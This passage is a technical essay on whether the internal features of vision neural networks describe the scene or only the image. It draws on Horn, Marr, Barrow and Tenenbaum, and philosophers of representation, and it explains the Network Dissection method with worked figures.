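# Tests of whether the features of vision networks describe the scene

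## What is the difference between processing an image and describing a scene?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information about the world from images. A digital image is a grid of numbers, each of which records how much light reached one point of a sensor. Image processing programs turn one such grid into another, such as the same photograph with less noise or with its outlines highlighted. Other programs produce a scene description, which is an account of the surfaces and objects in front of the camera, their properties and the relations between them. For example, a scene description might include the facts that there is a cup on a table, that its handle points left and that it is about forty centimetres from the camera.

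The distinction is older than the neural networks now used for most computer vision, but they have made it useful again. Engineers who wrote vision programs by hand in the 1970s decided what each number in the program stood for, but nobody decides this for a trained network. Researchers look inside it afterwards, find parts that respond strongly to certain photographs, and give them names such as "curve detector" or "dog head". Such a name can refer to a pattern in the picture or to a thing in the world, and the people who use it often don't say which they mean.

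### Horn's three fields and two criteria

Berthold Horn, who worked on machine vision at MIT, opened his textbook *Robot Vision* (1986) with this difference. He named three fields from which machine vision had grown and argued that none of them does machine vision's central job.

Image processing makes new images from existing ones by suppressing noise, removing blur or accentuating edges, usually for a person to interpret. Pattern classification uses a set of measurements of an object, such as its height and weight, to assign the object to one of several known classes. The simple methods its practitioners devised for taking such measurements from images usually treat the image as a flat pattern of brightness, so they cannot handle an object that may be turned in any direction. Scene analysis turns a simple description into a richer one, so it needs the simple description to start with. Horn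 put the remaining step, generating a symbolic description from one or more images, at the centre of machine vision. "Symbolic" here means that the description consists of items that stand for things and relations ("block A rests on block B") instead of a brightness value for every point.

*From Image Analysis to Computer Vision* (Rosenfeld, 1998), a history by one of the field's founders, classifies programs by their input and output. Processing turns an image into another image, analysis turns an image into a description, and synthesis, which later became a large part of computer graphics, turns a description into an image. Rosenfeld also explains that the difference between describing an image and describing the objects in it hardly matters when the objects are flat, like print on a page or the thin slice of tissue that a microscope has in focus. A robot's camera, however, is close to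 objects and views them from angles that aren't known beforehand, and one object may hide part of another, so a description of the image is no longer an adequate description of the scene.

According to Horn, a description must bear some relationship to what the camera has imaged and contain all the information the task requires. His example is a robot arm that picks parts off a conveyor belt and loads each type into its own fixture. The parts lie at random positions and angles, so the arm needs the position, orientation and type of each part. A few numbers per part are enough, and the description can leave out colour and scratches. A program that inspects the same parts for damage would need the scratches but might not need the positions.

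In Horn's view, the right description depends on the task, because no object has a unique description. A thing can be described at many levels of detail and from many points of view, but never completely. He called this a potential philosophical snare and avoided it by asking only for a description that lets the system act appropriately. This makes his criteria, as they stand, too permissive to test a network.

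The housefly's vision illustrates how permissive Horn's two criteria are. David Marr, whose work at MIT in the 1970s set much of the field's agenda, described it in his book *Vision* (1982). According to Marr, one system in the fly triggers a landing when the visual field expands fast enough. Another steers by the angle at which a small moving patch appears and how fast that angle changes. This works for chasing another fly a few inches away, but it also makes the fly chase falling leaves. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of a surface. Yet its signals depend on what is in front of it and contain what it needs to get about, so they would meet both of Horn's criteria.

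### From brightness values to blocks

In the textbook, Horn illustrates scene analysis with a line drawing of toy blocks. Because the example starts with the lines already drawn, Horn used it to show what scene analysis leaves out. The whole route from camera to description is easier to follow if we include the missing half, which gets from the camera image to the lines.

Suppose a small white block stands on a larger one, lit from the upper left. The image is a grid of brightness values, which might be near 200 for the top faces, 120 for the left faces and 60 for the right faces. The grid doesn't mark where one face stops and another begins, so the first job is to find where neighbouring values jump and join those places up. *The Binford-Horn Line-Finder* (Horn, 1971) describes a program that did this for camera images. One phase marked edge points by following lines across the image, and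 later phases used rules of thumb to turn the fragments into clean lines and corners. The program used no higher-level understanding of blocks. It produced a drawing, in effect a list of segments with their end points.

This list of segments is already a symbolic description, but it describes the picture, not the scene. It records where each segment starts and ends in the image plane. Mackworth, in *Interpreting Pictures of Polyhedral Scenes*, treated the problem as relating two domains, the picture and whatever it depicts. In the next step, a program has to go from describing the first to describing the second.

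It does so by working out what each line could be in three dimensions. A line may show a convex edge, where two faces meet and point outward like the rim of a table, a concave edge, where they meet like a wall and a floor, or an occluding edge, where a near surface hides a farther one. Most combinations of these at a corner are physically impossible. David Waltz, another MIT researcher, catalogued the possible corners, including those with shadows, and then applied consistency rules, such as that a line must be of the same type along its whole length. His method discards any interpretation of a corner that is inconsistent with every interpretation of a neighbouring corner. Marr reports that for drawings with shadows this often left only one interpretation. In the example, the lines along the foot of the small block are classified as concave, which fits a block standing on something. The program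 can then group the regions into two solids and record that one supports the other.

So the final description contains solids and support, neither of which appears in the grid of brightness values. It also depends entirely on the drawing. Horn, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Science of Image Understanding*, noted that work on toy blocks left the drawing to "some other subsystem". That subsystem had an easy task, because the blocks were matte white, the background was black and every edge was straight. Marr concluded that the hope of generalising from this toy world to richer ones had failed. Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978), in *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, went further and argued that nobody could extract a perfect line drawing from brightness alone, because the size of a jump in brightness is a poor guide to its physical cause. For example, a shadow on a smooth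 floor can produce a strong edge, while the boundary between two white objects may produce almost none.

### What Marr meant by "explicit"

Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. He gave numerals as an example. The Arabic numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral 100101 makes explicit how the same number breaks down into powers of two. A reader can tell at a glance whether a number written in Arabic numerals is a power of ten, but it takes some work to tell whether it is a power of two. The reverse is true of binary numerals. Both numerals fully specify the number, but every representation makes some information explicit and leaves other information in the background, where it may be quite hard to recover.

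On this view, an image is itself a representation, one that makes explicit the brightness at each point. The shape of the cup affects those brightness values, and a person can work it out from them, but it is not explicit in them. Marr defined vision as the process that turns this representation into others from which facts about the world are easier to recover. He did not specify how to measure "easier". Researchers who study neural networks have since done so by testing whether a simple weighted sum of a network's internal values is enough to recover a given fact.

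Marr proposed three stages after the image itself. The *primal sketch* makes explicit the changes in brightness and their two-dimensional layout, as edge segments, blobs, line ends and groups of these. For the cup, it would hold two long, roughly parallel edges, a curve across the top and a smaller loop at the side. The *2.5-D sketch* makes explicit the orientation and rough distance of each visible patch of surface, and the places where either changes abruptly. It is called 2.5-D because it covers only what the viewer can see. It leaves out the back of the cup, and its distances change when the viewer moves. The *3-D model* describes the cup in coordinates fixed to the cup, as an upright cylinder with a handle attached at a certain place, and this description is the same from any viewpoint.

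Marr divided the process into stages because he thought it almost certainly impossible to get from brightness to a viewpoint-independent description in one step. In an earlier memo, *Representing Visual Information* (1977), he wrote that the early representations depend mostly on what one can compute from an image, while the later ones can suit the needs of recognition.

Marr's interest in shape came partly from a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington on patients with damage to the parietal lobe of the brain. Patients with damage on the right side could name a water pail seen from the side and say what it was for, but when they saw it from above they denied that it could be a pail. Patients with damage on the left side often could not name the object, but they could still show that they had grasped its shape, even from the unusual angle. Marr concluded that the brain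 stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that vision can work out the shape without recognising the object. Two groups of patients are weak evidence for a theory of vision, but the observation does distinguish naming an object from describing it. Most of the well-known vision networks were trained to name objects.

### Intrinsic images

Barrow and Tenenbaum, working at SRI International in California, started from the physics of why shape is so hard to get at. For an ideally matte surface lit from a single point, they wrote the brightness *L* at a point in the image as

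*L* = *I* × *R* × cos *i*

where *I* is the strength of the light that arrives, *R* is the reflectance of the surface (the share of light it sends back, high for white paint and low for black), and *i* is the angle between the incoming light and the direction in which the surface faces. Say that the camera records a brightness of 50. A light of strength 100 on grey paint with reflectance 0.5, facing the light directly, gives 50. The same light on perfectly white paint tilted by 60 degrees gives 50 as well, since cos 60° is 0.5. So does a light of half the strength on white paint that faces it. One equation has three unknowns, and infinitely many combinations fit.

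They proposed that early vision should undo this mixture by producing a set of maps aligned with the photograph, which they called intrinsic images. Separate maps would give the distance, orientation and reflectance of the surfaces and the light falling on each point. Each map would also mark where its property changes abruptly. Adelson and Pentland later illustrated the purpose of these maps with a figure containing two kinds of edge. The paint changes shade at one edge, and the surface bends at the other, so that light strikes it at a new angle. Both edges appear in a photograph as jumps in brightness, but in intrinsic images the painted edge belongs in the reflectance map and the bend in the orientation map.

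To separate the maps, a program has to make assumptions about the world, such as that surfaces are mostly continuous, that paint is mostly uniform across a surface, and that light mostly varies smoothly except at shadows. Barrow and Tenenbaum suggested looking at a nearby painted wall. Its brightness changes gradually from one side to the other, and a viewer attributes this to the light because the wall's straight edge suggests that the wall is flat. Seen through a narrow tube that hides the edge, the same patch with the same brightness values could equally well be a surface that curves away. The viewer needs the surroundings to tell which interpretation is right.

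They outlined a procedure for a world of smooth, unpatterned objects, like coloured Play-Doh, under light of known strength and direction, and said they were far from ready for the full complexity of real scenes. They had better evidence that the maps were useful. Colleagues at SRI had built a laser rangefinder that measured distance and apparent reflectance directly, and with those measurements even crude methods could separate one surface from another.

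Intrinsic images also complicate Horn's distinction. A distance map is a grid of numbers that looks like a grey photograph on a screen, but it records how far away things are. The primal sketch, by contrast, is made of symbols but describes the image. So whether a representation looks like an image doesn't determine whether it describes the image.

| | Grid of values | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| About the image | A sharpened photograph | The primal sketch; a list of line segments |
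| About the scene | A distance or reflectance map | The 3-D model; "block A rests on block B" |

This matters for neural networks because nearly everything inside them is a grid of numbers, and the format alone does not show which row of the table a given grid belongs to.

### What is inside a vision network

A neural network for vision is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, called layers, that starts from the numbers of the image. The layers contain adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The most familiar form of training uses millions of labeled photographs. For each one, it compares the network's output with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In Horn's terms, the finished network is a pattern classifier that takes its own measurements. Because the error depends only on the network's final answer,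 the network may or may not form anything resembling a distance map or a 3-D model along the way.

The layers of a *convolutional network* consist of small filters. For example, a filter might have nine weights in a three-by-three square, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, and adds up the products. If the patch is evenly bright, the result is 0. If its left column has brightness 10 and its right column 90, the result is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. Sliding the same filter across the whole image produces a grid of results, with high values wherever the image gets brighter from left to right. The network usually sets negative results to zero.

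Each filter, together with its output, is a *unit* of the network (researchers also say "channel" or "neuron"). The grid it produces for a given image is its *activation map*. A layer may have hundreds of units. The filters of the next layer take all of these maps as input, so a unit there can respond to a combination, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Units in later layers cover larger parts of the image, so they can use the kind of surroundings needed to resolve the painted wall example.

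A *vision transformer* instead cuts the image into square patches. In a common set-up, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of often 768 numbers, and adds information about where the patch lies in the image. In a step called attention, it computes a score for every pair of patches from their two vectors and converts the scores for each patch into shares that add up to one. It then adds to that patch's vector a blend of information from the others, weighted by those shares. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the cycle repeats a dozen times or more. From the first layer on, a patch in one corner can draw on a patch in the opposite corner. Here a unit is one of the 768 positions in the vector, and its activation map is the 14-by-14 grid of values at that position across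 the patches.

A *feature* is a unit, or a combination of units, that one treats as standing for something. Researchers look at combinations because nothing in training restricts each unit to one meaning. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, perhaps cat faces and the fronts of cars. A combination can be described by a direction. If **h** is the vector of activations at one position and **v** is a vector of length one in the chosen direction, the value of the feature is the product **v** · **h**, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. With only two units, activations of (3, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A single unit is the special case in which **v** has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for finding the interesting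 ones. A popular method is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second model trained to express each vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

People want to know what features mean mainly because a network's score on familiar photographs poorly predicts its performance on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a network separates cows from camels almost perfectly, and one of its features responds strongly to every photograph of a cow. The feature may be responding to the animal, in which case the network should recognize a cow on a beach, or to green grass, in which case it will probably fail there. The label "cow feature" fits both cases equally well. An engineer who knew that the feature responded to grass could add beach photographs to the training set or remove the feature's influence. The output of the little edge filter is ambiguous in the same way, since it returns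 240 for a change of paint, a bend in the surface and the border of a shadow.

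## Can the difference be turned into a test of a network?

Researchers who have looked inside vision networks disagree about whether the features there have anything to do with the world. David Chapman takes the more sceptical position in a chapter on image classifiers, which are networks trained to name what a photograph shows. The chapter is part of *Gradient Dissent*, the more technical companion to *Better without AI*, his book about the risks of current AI systems. According to the summary in Fluidity's *Classifying Images* (2025), the audiobook version of the chapter, these networks can be understood as algorithms, and they get their power from checking in parallel for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. In the chapter, Chapman developed a suspicion he had voiced publicly in February 2016, that classifiers probably used colour and texture in ways that amount to cheating.

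In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between the units of one trained classifier. By contrast, these connections seemed to them to be "meaningful algorithms corresponding to facts about the world". The paper describes connections that combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head, and wheels and windows into a car.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Both hold that a person can work out what the parts of a classifier compute, and Chapman's chapter lists *Zoom In* among the works it draws on. Suppose the unit that responds to cars does so whenever one unit detects dark round patches low in some region and another detects shiny four-sided patches above them. A follower of Olah could call this a car assembled from its parts, while a follower of Chapman could call it two shallow patterns in the right places. Both descriptions fit every response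 to ordinary photographs of cars, so more of those photographs won't distinguish them. A photograph of wallpaper printed with wheels and windows, or of a car seen from underneath, might.

A test would have to give different results for a unit that responds to cars and a unit that responds to pictures that look a certain way. Three obvious candidates fail to do this.

### Format, information and Horn's criteria

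The first candidate test is whether a layer's format is a grid or a list of statements. Distance maps and the primal sketch show that format doesn't determine what a representation is about. The test also couldn't distinguish one convolutional layer from another, because they all output stacks of grids.

Applying the test only to the last layer of a classifier doesn't fix it. That layer usually puts out one number per class ("leopard: 0.97, sofa: 0.01"), which looks more like a list of statements, but the network may have arrived at 0.97 by measuring how spotted the picture is. More generally, we can convert either format into the other without changing what it is about. For example, we can write the activation map of the edge filter from the previous section as a list of entries such as "240 at row 3, column 5; 0 at row 3, column 6". The list has the format of a description, but it is about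 the same jumps in brightness as the grid.

A second candidate is information content, since a layer that describes the scene must contain information about it. A standard measure is the *mutual information* between a scene variable *s* and an observation, which is the average number of bits by which the observation reduces our uncertainty about *s*. If a surface is equally likely to be a bump or a dent, we start with one bit of uncertainty, and an observation that always reveals which it is provides one bit.

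The trouble is that the photograph itself gets the highest possible score. If *x* is the image and *f* is whatever a network does to it up to some layer, then

*I*(*s*; *f*(*x*)) ≤ *I*(*s*; *x*)

where *I* stands for mutual information. This result, called the data processing inequality, holds because *f* has nothing to work with except *x*. A network can keep information about the scene or lose it, but it can't add any that wasn't in the image. So if containing the information were enough, the raw pixels would be the best scene description of all, and the later layers could at most equal them. The same goes for a photograph whose 50,176 pixels (224 × 224) someone has shuffled according to a fixed list. No person could see anything in it, yet no information is gone, because whoever has the list can put every pixel back.

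A low score on the measure can rule out a scene description, though a high score can't establish one. For example, where brightness falls from 90 to 10 instead of rising, the edge filter gives 3 × (10 − 90) = −240, which the network sets to zero. The result is also zero for an evenly bright patch, so any later computation that uses only this unit's output treats the two patches the same.

The third candidate is Horn's two criteria, that a description be related to the thing imaged and contain enough information for the task. These criteria exclude little, since a classifier that relies on texture meets them as easily as the housefly does.

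In a 2015 post about a leopard-print sofa that classifiers took for a big cat, Artem Khurshudov guessed that this happens because such sofas are so rare, in life and in the standard collections of photographs, that a classifier can ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. In a training set of ninety-nine leopards and one plain sofa, a program that always answers "leopard" is wrong on only 1% of the images, but it fails Horn's first criterion because its answer bears no relationship to the image. A program that answers "leopard" when it finds black spots on a yellowish ground meets both criteria. Its answer depends on the image and contains everything the task requires, because the spotted things in this set are exactly the leopards. This program will still call the leopard-print sofa a leopard.

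A defender of Horn could reply that the real task was to recognise leopards in any scene, including scenes with sofas, and that the spot program fails at that task. This is fair, but someone then has to define the task by choosing the range of furniture, lighting and backgrounds over which the description must hold, and Horn's criteria provide no way to choose it.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about a version of the same problem. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond best to a small dark object moving about in view. The frog uses such signals to snap at flies, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet. The signal could stand for a small moving shadow on the retina, a small dark thing in the air, a fly, or food, and in the frog's pond these nearly always occur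 together. If the signal stands for food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it stands for the shadow, the signal was correct even though the pellet was not food.

The usual terms are *proximal* for the stimulus that reaches the sense organ and *distal* for the object in the world. They correspond to the two readings of the "cow feature", except that a network's proximal stimulus is the grid of pixels.

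Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) discusses an even simpler creature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this steers them downward, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into the oxygen and kill them. We could say that the magnets then indicate the wrong direction for avoiding oxygen, or equally that they indicate the correct direction of the local magnetic field, and nothing about the bacterium rules out the second reading.

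Dretske thought that the case changes once a creature can detect the same object in several ways. If an animal can detect a predator by its outline, smell or call, and each of these produces the same internal state, then the state no longer goes along with any single stimulus, but the predator is common to all its occurrences. A critic can still say that the state stands for "this outline or this smell or this call", so Dretske added that an animal that keeps learning new signs of the predator has no fixed list of this kind.

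This is a problem for vision networks because most of them stop learning when training ends. From then on, a fixed set of images activates a given unit, even if nobody could ever list them all. So the critic's interpretation of the unit is still possible, at least in principle.

Other answers appeal to what the state is *for*, given its history. Karen Neander, most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), argued from the brains of toads that the state which precedes a snap stands for something of roughly the right size and shape, moving in the right way. She argued that it does not stand for food, because the toad's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value. She also argued that the state stands for the thing outside rather than the pattern of light on the retina, because the system has the function of responding to the thing *by* responding to the light, and not the other way round.

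A network has something like a history too, since training changed its weights in whatever direction reduced the error. But training rewarded a response to spots exactly as much as a response to leopards wherever the two appeared together, so the label "leopard" doesn't show that a leopard unit is for leopards. Neander's approach, as far as it can be applied to networks, would probably pick out whatever property the unit causally responds to, and we would still need an experiment to find out which property that is.

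Tyler Burge's answer in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) is the most useful here because it comes close to describing an experiment. In Burge's view, *perceptual constancy* distinguishes perception, which is about things in the world, from mere registration of stimuli. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a property of a thing as the same while the stimulation it causes varies.

Size is a good example. A cup eight centimetres tall covers about 11.4 degrees of the visual field at a distance of 40 centimetres, and about 5.7 degrees at 80 centimetres. When the cup moves back, a state that stands for the extent of the retinal image has to change by half, while a state that stands for the size of the cup has to stay the same. A jug sixteen centimetres tall at 80 centimetres covers the same 11.4 degrees as the near cup, so a state that stands for image extent must be the same for both,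 and a state that stands for object size must differ, provided there are cues to distance. The test needs both comparisons because a state that never changes would pass the first without representing size.

A constancy test can't settle all the philosophers' questions. It can't decide between "fly" and "food", because the two can stay together through every change of distance and light. It also can't rule out that the network relies on a list of patterns, since a long enough list could produce a constant response over any range tested. Chapman claims both that the network checks for very many simple patterns and that what they amount to is shallow. A constancy experiment tests only the second claim. A network might check for a million simple patterns and combine them so well that the result tracked the real size of a cup at every distance tested, in which case the first claim would be true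 and the second misleading.

### Writing the image as *x* = *g*(*s*, *n*)

To turn this into something that applies to any scene variable, it helps to write the image as

*x* = *g*(*s*, *n*)

Here *s* is the scene variable under test, such as the identity of an animal or the slant of a surface. The nuisance variables *n* are everything else that affects the picture, such as the lighting, the background and the position of the camera. The function *g* is image formation, which turns a scene into a grid of pixels. Barrow and Tenenbaum's equation for the brightness of a matte surface is a small part of *g*. In a test of surface tilt, tilt is *s*, and light and paint belong to *n*, but in a test of paint, tilt belongs to *n*.

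Horn illustrated what happens when *n* changes and *s* doesn't with three photographs of the same group of buildings in Montreal, taken from the same hotel window under different lighting. The brightness patterns in direct sun and under cloud differ greatly, yet one still recognises the buildings at once. He also argued that vision should give us a description of the world, not recover the world itself by running *g* backwards. A feature that describes *s* can therefore discard *n*.

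Write φ(*x*) for the value of a feature on image *x*. Burge's two-sided comparison then becomes two requirements:

φ(*g*(*s*, *n*)) ≈ φ(*g*(*s*, *n*′)) and φ(*g*(*s*, *n*)) ≠ φ(*g*(*s*′, *n*))

If a feature describes a scene variable, it should hold steady when only the nuisance variables change, and it should change when the scene variable does.

A simple example shows why ordinary photographs are poorly suited to checking this. Let *s* be +1 for a bump on a wall and −1 for a dent, and let *n* be +1 when the light comes from above and −1 when it comes from below. A bump lit from above is brighter on its upper side, and so is a dent lit from below. The other two combinations are brighter on the lower side. Let *a* be +1 when the upper side is brighter and −1 when the lower side is. Then *a* = *s* × *n*.

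Suppose a network has a unit that outputs *a*, that bumps and dents are equally common, and that the light comes from above in 95 of every 100 photographs, whatever the surface. The unit will then match "bump or dent" 95 times out of 100 and provide about 0.71 of the one bit needed to tell them apart. The photographs that activate it most strongly would show nineteen bumps for every dent, so a researcher who looked at them would very likely name it a bump detector. In a set of photographs where the light comes from below half the time, the same unit, with the same weights, would match the surface 50 times out of 100 and provide zero bits. The 0.71 therefore depended largely on how the surfaces were lit. Two photographs of the same bump, one lit from above and one from below, would have shown that the unit's output changes with the lighting even when the surface does not.

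However, if *g*(*s*, *n*) and *g*(*s*′, *n*′) are the same grid of pixels, every feature has the same value for both, because a feature is a function of the pixels. This happens with a close-up of the wall that shows the shading but no sign of the lamp, as it did with the patch of painted wall seen through a narrow tube. In these cases, even the best possible feature will follow whichever interpretation is more likely. A network shouldn't fail the test for that, so the test needs images in which the rest of the picture shows which interpretation is correct.

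### Five conditions

Each of the failed tests was meant to detect a property worth having. The format test was a clumsy way to check whether the parts of a description stay separate and attached to the right objects. The information test was meant to show that the facts about the scene are available. Horn's first criterion requires the description to be related to the scene, and his second relates it to a task. The claim that Olah's side of the dispute makes most directly, that people can understand the features, adds a fifth condition. Each condition needs a different experiment.

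| Condition | What an experiment checks |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Whether people can state what activates the feature and predict its response to new images |
| Explicitness | Whether a simple readout, such as a weighted sum, recovers *s* from the activations |
| Dependence on the scene | Whether the feature changes with *s* and holds steady when only *n* changes |
| Structure | Whether the activations keep track of which property belongs to which object, and of how the objects are related |
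| Use | Whether a change to the feature changes the output in the way that its supposed meaning predicts |

They are worth testing separately because a network can meet any one of them while it fails another.

The edge filter is easy to understand, since anyone who knows its nine weights can work out its response to any patch of a photograph. It still fails the condition of dependence, because its response of 240 can come from paint, slant or shadow. A feature might also meet the condition without being intelligible. It might follow some mixture of distance and slant that no language has a word for, and a robot could still steer by it well. A piece in Communications of the ACM raises a similar case, a dog classifier that works impressively although nobody can tell what its nodes represent. Horn made the related point that when a person interprets a program's output, it is harder to determine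 whether the program has solved the vision problem. A person who sees a cup in a blurry map may have done part of the program's work.

The notion of explicitness builds on Marr's idea about numerals. David Kirsh argued in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that we tend to think of explicit information as simply there, like a word printed on a page. In his view, explicitness depends more on how quickly a process can get and use the information than on the form in which it is stored. It follows that information is explicit only relative to a particular reader. The message of an encrypted letter, for example, is not explicit to someone who can't decrypt it, even though the letter is printed on a page.

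The usual reader for a network is a weighted sum with a threshold. This reader can miss information that a layer contains, as the bump on the wall shows. Suppose a layer has one unit for the shading, *a*, and another for the direction of the light, *n*. Together they determine the shape, because *s* = *a* × *n*, but no weighted sum of the two separates bumps from dents. That would take weights *u* and *v* and a constant *c* such that *ua* + *vn* + *c* is positive for every bump and negative for every dent. The bumps are (*a*, *n*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so we need *u* + *v* + *c* > 0 and −*u* − *v* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives 2*c* > 0. The dents are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding their two conditions gives 2*c* < 0, so no such weights exist. If a later layer has a unit that computes the product, a single weight on that unit is enough. The shape is then explicit, although the later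 layer contains no more information than the earlier one.

Limiting the test to weighted sums is somewhat arbitrary. The best argument for this limit is that the next layer of the network also starts with weighted sums, so what a weighted sum can recover is roughly what the next layer can easily use.

A layer can meet the explicitness condition without meeting the use condition. If two units have the values *h*₁ and *h*₂, *h*₂ equals the distance to the nearest surface in metres, and the network's answer is 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂, then we can read the distance directly from the second unit. But changing that unit's value would not change the answer, because its weight is zero.

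Of the conditions, dependence on the scene comes closest to the original distinction, because a feature that doesn't meet it is about the picture. It is also a matter of degree. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, even individual neurons in the brain's inferotemporal cortex (a late stage of the visual system) show only "some degree of invariance to position and size". Any result therefore has to include the range of *n* tested. For example, Horn notes that methods for pure black-and-white images are useful only if any change in the object's orientation is a rotation in a plane parallel to the image. A feature built on such methods would pass every test with parts lying flat on a conveyor belt but fail when one part leaned against another.

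A set of features can meet this condition and still not amount to a description. Suppose a network has four units, for "something red", "something blue", "a cup" and "a plate", and each is accurate under any light and from any angle. All four would be active for a red cup beside a blue plate, and active to the same extent for a blue cup beside a red plate, so their values wouldn't show which thing is red. This failure of structure can also occur within a single object, because its parts need arranging too. The networks that Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) examined seemed to pick up local features of shape without the overall shape, as one would expect if they detected the parts but not how they fit together.

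A representation can also have structure without depending on the scene. In the 1970s, a program extracted a list of line segments from a picture of blocks. The list recorded exactly which lines met, but it described the picture rather than the blocks. A modern example would be a network that ties each label to the correct place but mistakes a spotted sofa for a leopard, and so reports a leopard to the left of a lamp in a living room.

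Testing the last condition, use, requires intervening in the network, for example by setting a unit to zero and seeing how the output changes. David Bau and colleagues did this with a network that names types of place. According to *What One Neuron Knows*, a summary of that work, the network could no longer recognise ski resorts after they switched off its units for snow, mountains, trees and houses. To meet the condition in the table, the output must change in the way the unit's supposed meaning predicts, because almost any damage to a network changes its output somehow. If switching off a snow unit made the network as much worse at recognising kitchens as at recognising ski resorts, the name "snow" would be in doubt.

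But showing that a network uses a unit doesn't establish what the unit responds to, either. If a network recognises cows by the grass under them, switching off its grass feature will ruin its score on cows, and a researcher who had named it the cow feature would see the result they expected. If Chapman is right that the patterns are shallow, we should expect features like this, which matter a great deal to the output but respond to the look of the picture. There is some evidence for this in older networks. *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (Quanta Magazine, 2019) describes experiments in which four classifiers mostly went by texture where people went by shape. Some later networks rely on shape much more. If Olah and colleagues are right that the connections correspond to facts about the world, the car unit should still respond to cars when the wheels are out of sight, and should not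 respond to the wallpaper.

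## Does a feature match something that has a name?

Photographs whose contents people have outlined and labelled provide a low-effort way to name features. Once people have outlined every lamp in a large set of photographs, a program can check whether a unit is active inside the outlines and inactive outside them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this check into a procedure for any convolutional network, and most later work on naming features extends it or reacts to it. A good match supplies a word for what activates the unit, so it mainly helps show that the unit is intelligible. It is harder to tell whether the match also shows that the unit depends on the scene.

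### Network Dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues first merged five labelled image sets into one, which they called Broden. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to an exact set of pixels, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

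The program runs the network on every image and collects the activation maps of one unit. It sets that unit's threshold at the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. If each map has 10 × 10 positions and there are 60,000 images, the unit produces six million values, and the highest 30,000 count as active. Each unit needs its own threshold because one unit's values may go up to 5 and another's up to 500.

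A 10-by-10 map is much coarser than a photograph, so the program enlarges it to the photograph's size by interpolation, which fills the gaps with intermediate values. For instance, it puts a 4 halfway between neighbouring values of 2 and 6. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask. If the threshold is 5, the mask starts three quarters of the way from the 2 to the 6.

The last step compares this mask with the labelled pixels of every concept. The measure is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

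IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

Here *M*ₖ(*x*) is the mask of unit *k* on image *x*, *L*꜀(*x*) is the set of pixels labelled with concept *c*, and the vertical bars count pixels. Over all images with labels of the relevant kind, the top line adds up the pixels in both the mask and the labelled set, and the bottom line adds up the pixels in at least one of them. An IoU of 1 means the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels, and 0 means it is never active on any of them. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest score.

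This cut-off is low. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and the two regions share 77. The union has 1,000 + 1,000 − 77 = 1,923 pixels, and 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. The unit therefore counts as a lamp detector, even though 923 of its active pixels are not on a lamp and it misses 923 of the lamp pixels.

Sharing 77 pixels with lamps is far more than chance would produce, but it is weak evidence that a unit detects lamps. Because a unit is active on about 0.5% of all pixels, 1,000 active pixels imply about 200,000 pixels in total. If the lamp pixels were scattered among these at random, about 5 of them would fall inside the unit's mask, giving an IoU of 5/1,995, or 0.0025, which is one-sixteenth of the cut-off. However, lamps often stand on bedside tables, so a unit that responded to the edges of bedside tables would probably also overlap with lamps more than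 chance predicts. The program also tries hundreds of names on each unit and keeps the best one, which makes a high overlap by chance more likely.

The threshold affects which names can be a unit's best match. If a colour fills a quarter of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of them can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.25 = 0.02, even if every active pixel has that colour. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the usual threshold, but the best match for both at a looser threshold was the colour brown. They preferred the strict threshold because it reveals what a unit is most selective for. This is reasonable, but "horse" then describes only the strongest 0.5% of that unit's activations, while "brown" fits a larger share of them.

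### Which units get names

Most of the detailed results concern AlexNet, an early convolutional network with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise types of place. Zhou and colleagues also had people describe its units, which let them count the describable units in each layer without relying on the IoU cut-off. Raters wrote a phrase describing the image patches that activated each unit most, and other raters judged whether the phrase was valid. Another group then judged the names that Network Dissection had produced for the units with valid descriptions.

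| Layer | Units with a valid description | Of these, colour or texture | Of these, objects | Program's names that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
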